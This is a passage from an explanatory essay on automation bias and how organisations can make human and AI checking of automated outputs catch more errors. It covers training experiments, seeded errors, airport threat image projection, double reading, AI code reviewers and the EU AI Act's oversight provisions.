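| Answer implied but not stated | Bo and colleagues | Wrong advice followed 37% of the time instead of 56% | More time, and less use of helpful advice on a second task |
| Questions about the AI's plan | Ghosh and colleagues | No significant reduction in missed errors | An extra step for every output |
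| Links to sources | Sunnie Kim and others | Less reliance on wrong answers | The checker must open and read them |

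## Which changes to training, incentives and review procedure work?

Training can give checkers practice in noticing when a system fails, whereas an on-screen warning only tells them that it can. Employers can also change what checkers are held accountable for, test them with seeded errors, or add a second reviewer, either human or AI.

### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 23 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and listed the repair steps. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking to display tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

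The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, one group also experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the other group saw it work perfectly. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th, for an error rate of 21 percent.

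At the first missed alarm, 80 percent of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. At the second, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The first group apparently learned about as much from one missed alarm as the second group had learned from the training.

Neither experience prepared the students for the wrong diagnosis. Although the aid had just missed two faults, 74 percent of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. All of these figures are false acceptance rates, and the researchers did not measure confidence.

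Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave participants wrong diagnoses during training. These participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not check the system more often while the aid was silent. Training therefore needs to include every important way an aid can fail. A radiologist who has practised only with false marks may still be unprepared for a tumour the software does not mark.

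Students who rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis had already been checking its work more thoroughly. For the first nine faults, they had looked at 89 percent of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 49 percent for students who later followed the wrong one. But about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that could have disproved it. Reminding these students to check would not have helped, because they needed to get better at interpreting the readings.

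Instruction alone can reduce some errors. In the experiment that compared pairs of students with individuals, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey nevertheless concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Both findings can be true if training makes the errors less common without eliminating them.

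It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that seeing an aid fail affected people more than seeing it work properly, which suggests the lesson might last for a while. But Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the same day as the training, whereas a checker at work may go months without seeing an error.

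Training in the subject itself may also help. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, 210 people diagnosed wounds with an AI's advice, and those with certified training in wound care agreed with its wrong advice less often. The researchers did not assign people to this training at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

### Being answerable for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their work, but the effect depends on which part they have to justify. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same three researchers who had trained students about automation bias held students responsible for different aspects of a simulated flying task. Students made fewer omission and commission errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An employer who mainly counts how many outputs each checker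 clears per hour makes staff answerable for speed instead.

Accountability did not clearly help professionals. Mosier and colleagues found that holding airline pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they reported this afterwards, so those who had done well may have been more willing to claim responsibility. Professional pilots may also feel responsible for a flight whatever an experimenter tells them, which would leave little room for improvement.

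Pay combined with immediate feedback reduced false acceptances from 80 to 58 percent in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment. Most employers cannot give immediate feedback because they do not yet know which outputs are wrong, except where they have seeded the errors themselves.

### How airports use planted threats

Airport screeners search thousands of X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It typically does this for 1 to 4 percent of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025).

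A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether the software planted it. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the item; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. A message also appears when a screener misses a planted item (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

The planted items are a useful measure of performance. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of them, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79 percent of the real items, and those who did better on planted items also did better in the covert tests. The screeners were searching X-rays rather than checking a system's verdicts, so the share of items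 they missed is not a false acceptance rate. The airport did not record how confident the screeners were.

It is harder to show that planting threats makes screeners better at finding real ones. Scores on planted items rose over the four years, but the screeners may simply have become familiar with the pictures. In a simulation described in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), changing how often threats appeared shifted screeners' threshold for raising an alarm. If planted threats work the same way, screeners will find more weapons but also search more harmless bags, which may be worthwhile at an airport.

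The evidence on alertness is mixed. Screeners in the same simulation performed as well after 60 minutes as at the start, with or without breaks, although breaks reduced their distress. But CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, cites a study of planted threats at real checkpoints in which performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Neither result shows whether planted threats made the screeners more alert.

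Planted threats can also mislead. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of the images, and 34 percent showed visible flaws or unrealistic situations. Screeners who learn to recognise such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Buser and colleagues also warn that when the software reports that it planted nothing, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

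### Seeding errors among AI outputs

A law firm could use the same method on AI-written contract summaries. It could save mistakes that its lawyers had caught and put them into a few later summaries. The checker would decide whether to approve each summary and rate how confident she was. The firm would then tell her whether the summary contained a seeded error, and correct any such error before anyone relied on the summary. She would get prompt feedback on her approvals, including those she had felt sure of.

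Suppose she finds 18 of 20 seeded errors. Her estimated catch rate is 90 percent and her estimated false acceptance rate is 10 percent, but her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. If she had found 90 of 100, the range would be about 83 to 94 percent. If the firm seeds 2 percent of summaries and she checks 50 a day, she will see one seeded error a day and need 100 working days to reach 100. In airport screening, Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison of screeners takes about 100 planted items per screener, and that reaching the reliability they recommend for decisions that affect someone's job takes an average of 214.

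These ranges hold for real errors only if real errors resemble the seeded ones. At the airport, screeners did better on planted items than in covert tests. If the checker catches 90 percent of seeded errors but only 79 percent of real ones, she approves 21 of every 100 real errors, about twice the 10 expected from the test. The firm could make its test more realistic by including mistakes that reached clients as well as those its lawyers caught, since the caught ones may be easier to spot.

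Seeding errors also changes what the checker learns about the AI. If 0.5 percent of summaries are wrong and the firm plants errors in another 2 percent, four out of five errors she could find are planted. She may become more alert, but also more suspicious of good summaries than the AI's real error rate justifies, so the firm needs to track how many correct summaries she rejects.

### A second person with or without the first verdict

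An organisation can add a second checker instead of testing the first. In independent double reading, each checker judges the output without knowing what the other decided. Alternatively, the second checker can review the first one's verdict.

Suppose each checker misses 30 of every 100 errors. If their misses are unrelated, 9 errors will get past both. In practice, some errors are harder for everyone. If half the errors are easy and each checker misses 10 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50 percent, 13 will get past both. If the second checker sees the first one's approval and relaxes, she might miss 60 percent of the errors he missed, so 18 would get past both.

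Second readers of mammograms corrected a colleague's wrong reading less often than an AI's, which gives some reason to expect a second checker to defer to a colleague. However, nobody tested how these readers would have done without seeing any first reading. Hiding the colleague's verdict is also not enough to make the second check independent. Skitka's two-person crews did little better than individuals, possibly because both members relied on the same aid.

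Double reading can also increase wrong rejections. If each checker independently rejects 7 percent of correct outputs and either can block an output, the pair will block 13.5 percent of them. A third person can settle disagreements but won't see the errors that both checkers approved.

Seeing the first checker's verdict can help the second checker if it includes a note about a doubtful detail. An organisation could have the second checker record her own answer before she sees the note. But the radiologists in Pesapane's study often gave up correct readings after seeing an AI's wrong ones, so it would be safer to send any disagreement to a third person than to let the second checker quietly change her answer.

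### AI models as reviewers

People cannot review all the code that AI agents write, so many software teams have another AI review it first. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All the changes had passed the standard tests, but 55 (61 percent) were wrong. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Each reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering.

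| Reviewer | False acceptance rate, low effort | False acceptance rate, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted 59 percent of the wrong changes and rejected 9 percent of the right ones. They gave only a verdict and their reasons, so the study does not measure confidence.

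Fewer changes would be wrong in ordinary use. Shen and colleagues found that 16.7 percent of AI-written Django changes that pass the standard tests fail stricter ones. If an AI reviewer with the average rates above examined such changes, about 11 percent of those it approved would still be wrong. That is an improvement, but a person who skips reading the code because the AI approved it will let through most of the original errors.

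The strict tests may exaggerate the problem. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses AI reviewers in this way, though their results do little to promote the method.

The AI reviewers tested by Chen and colleagues had the opposite weakness. They caught nearly every seeded error, but some rejected many correct restaurant recommendations in a test where half the recommendations were wrong. The worst model rejected 58 percent of the correct recommendations when it saw no account of how they had been verified, and 96 percent when it saw the most detailed account. The rejection rates of two Claude models hardly changed. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described greatly reduced the wrong rejections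 but did not eliminate them.

An AI reviewer's confident rejection is another AI output for a person to check. Accepting a wrong rejection is also a false acceptance, and it means good work is thrown away. The reviewer's stated confidence may not indicate whether the rejection is correct, as Chen and colleagues found with one of their models.

Several AI reviewers may also make the same mistake. In *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight different set-ups. Each set-up's answers differed from the human-assigned topics on about 30 percent of questions. All eight gave the same answer for about three quarters of questions, but 21 percent of those unanimous answers differed from the human one. If an organisation approved every unanimous answer, its false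 trust rate would be 21 percent, assuming the human answers were right. Reviewers based on different models might share fewer errors.

Some organisations use an AI's own score to decide which outputs a person should see. In Yorke's experiment, the same cut-off sent 0.9 percent of outputs to a person under one set-up and 41 percent under another, although the set-ups were about equally accurate. Organisations therefore need to test a cut-off on the exact system that will use it, and again whenever that system changes.

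### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk systems, such as some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the digital omnibus move the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

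Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act places this duty on the wrong party, or on only one of the parties that should have it. The developer controls the display and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system decides how many outputs each person checks, how much time they have and what training they get. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it should cover this too.

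They also worry that developers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice, and argue that the law should instead demand measures that make the bias less likely. The experiments support this argument. All the students in Bahner and colleagues' study had heard that the aid could fail, but most of those who had received only this warning overlooked the first fault that did not trigger an alarm.

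Because the Act names no other bias, a developer might protect itself by encouraging people to reject outputs too readily. This would harm the organisation that uses the system and people who wrongly lose a benefit or a job offer.

Enforcement would be difficult because one wrong approval does not prove automation bias, since the person might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as approvals that took only a few seconds. But even a hasty approval might be correct, and people sometimes disagree about what counts as a correct output.

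In an example from Langer and colleagues, hiring software is supposed to select women at no less than 80 percent of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women for interviews. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the software has failed its developer's standard. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such ratios than on context. It is therefore unclear whether a manager who approves the list has accepted a wrong output.

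### Can oversight rules make people less safe?

The legal scholar Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection to oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are generally unable to do the checking these rules require, so the rules create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and the agency and the developer can then blame that person for failing to catch them.

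The evidence on false acceptance supports the first part of this argument, though not for every task. In the Swedish trial, radiologists who used AI found more cancers than those who didn't, and in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, advanced residents rejected nearly all the wrong risk estimates. Whether a check provides protection depends on the people, the system and the errors.

That is also the best reply to Green, because it lets an organisation test its oversight before relying on it. The organisation can seed errors, count how many correct outputs people reject, and compare the results with those of the AI alone. Green himself wants agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, so this reply largely agrees with him and makes testing a condition for keeping the rules.

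Current rules do not consistently impose that condition. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on the use of AI by public bodies. Both the British and EU documents call for testing and oversight, but the EU documents let developers make important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. A developer could report how accurate its software is without showing how many of the software's errors a typical checker would catch.

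Tests also cannot cover every decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that no standard outside the legal process can establish whether a judicial decision is correct. A court could plant an invented precedent in an AI-written case summary to see whether the judge notices, but it could not plant a wrong verdict in a case where reasonable judges would disagree.
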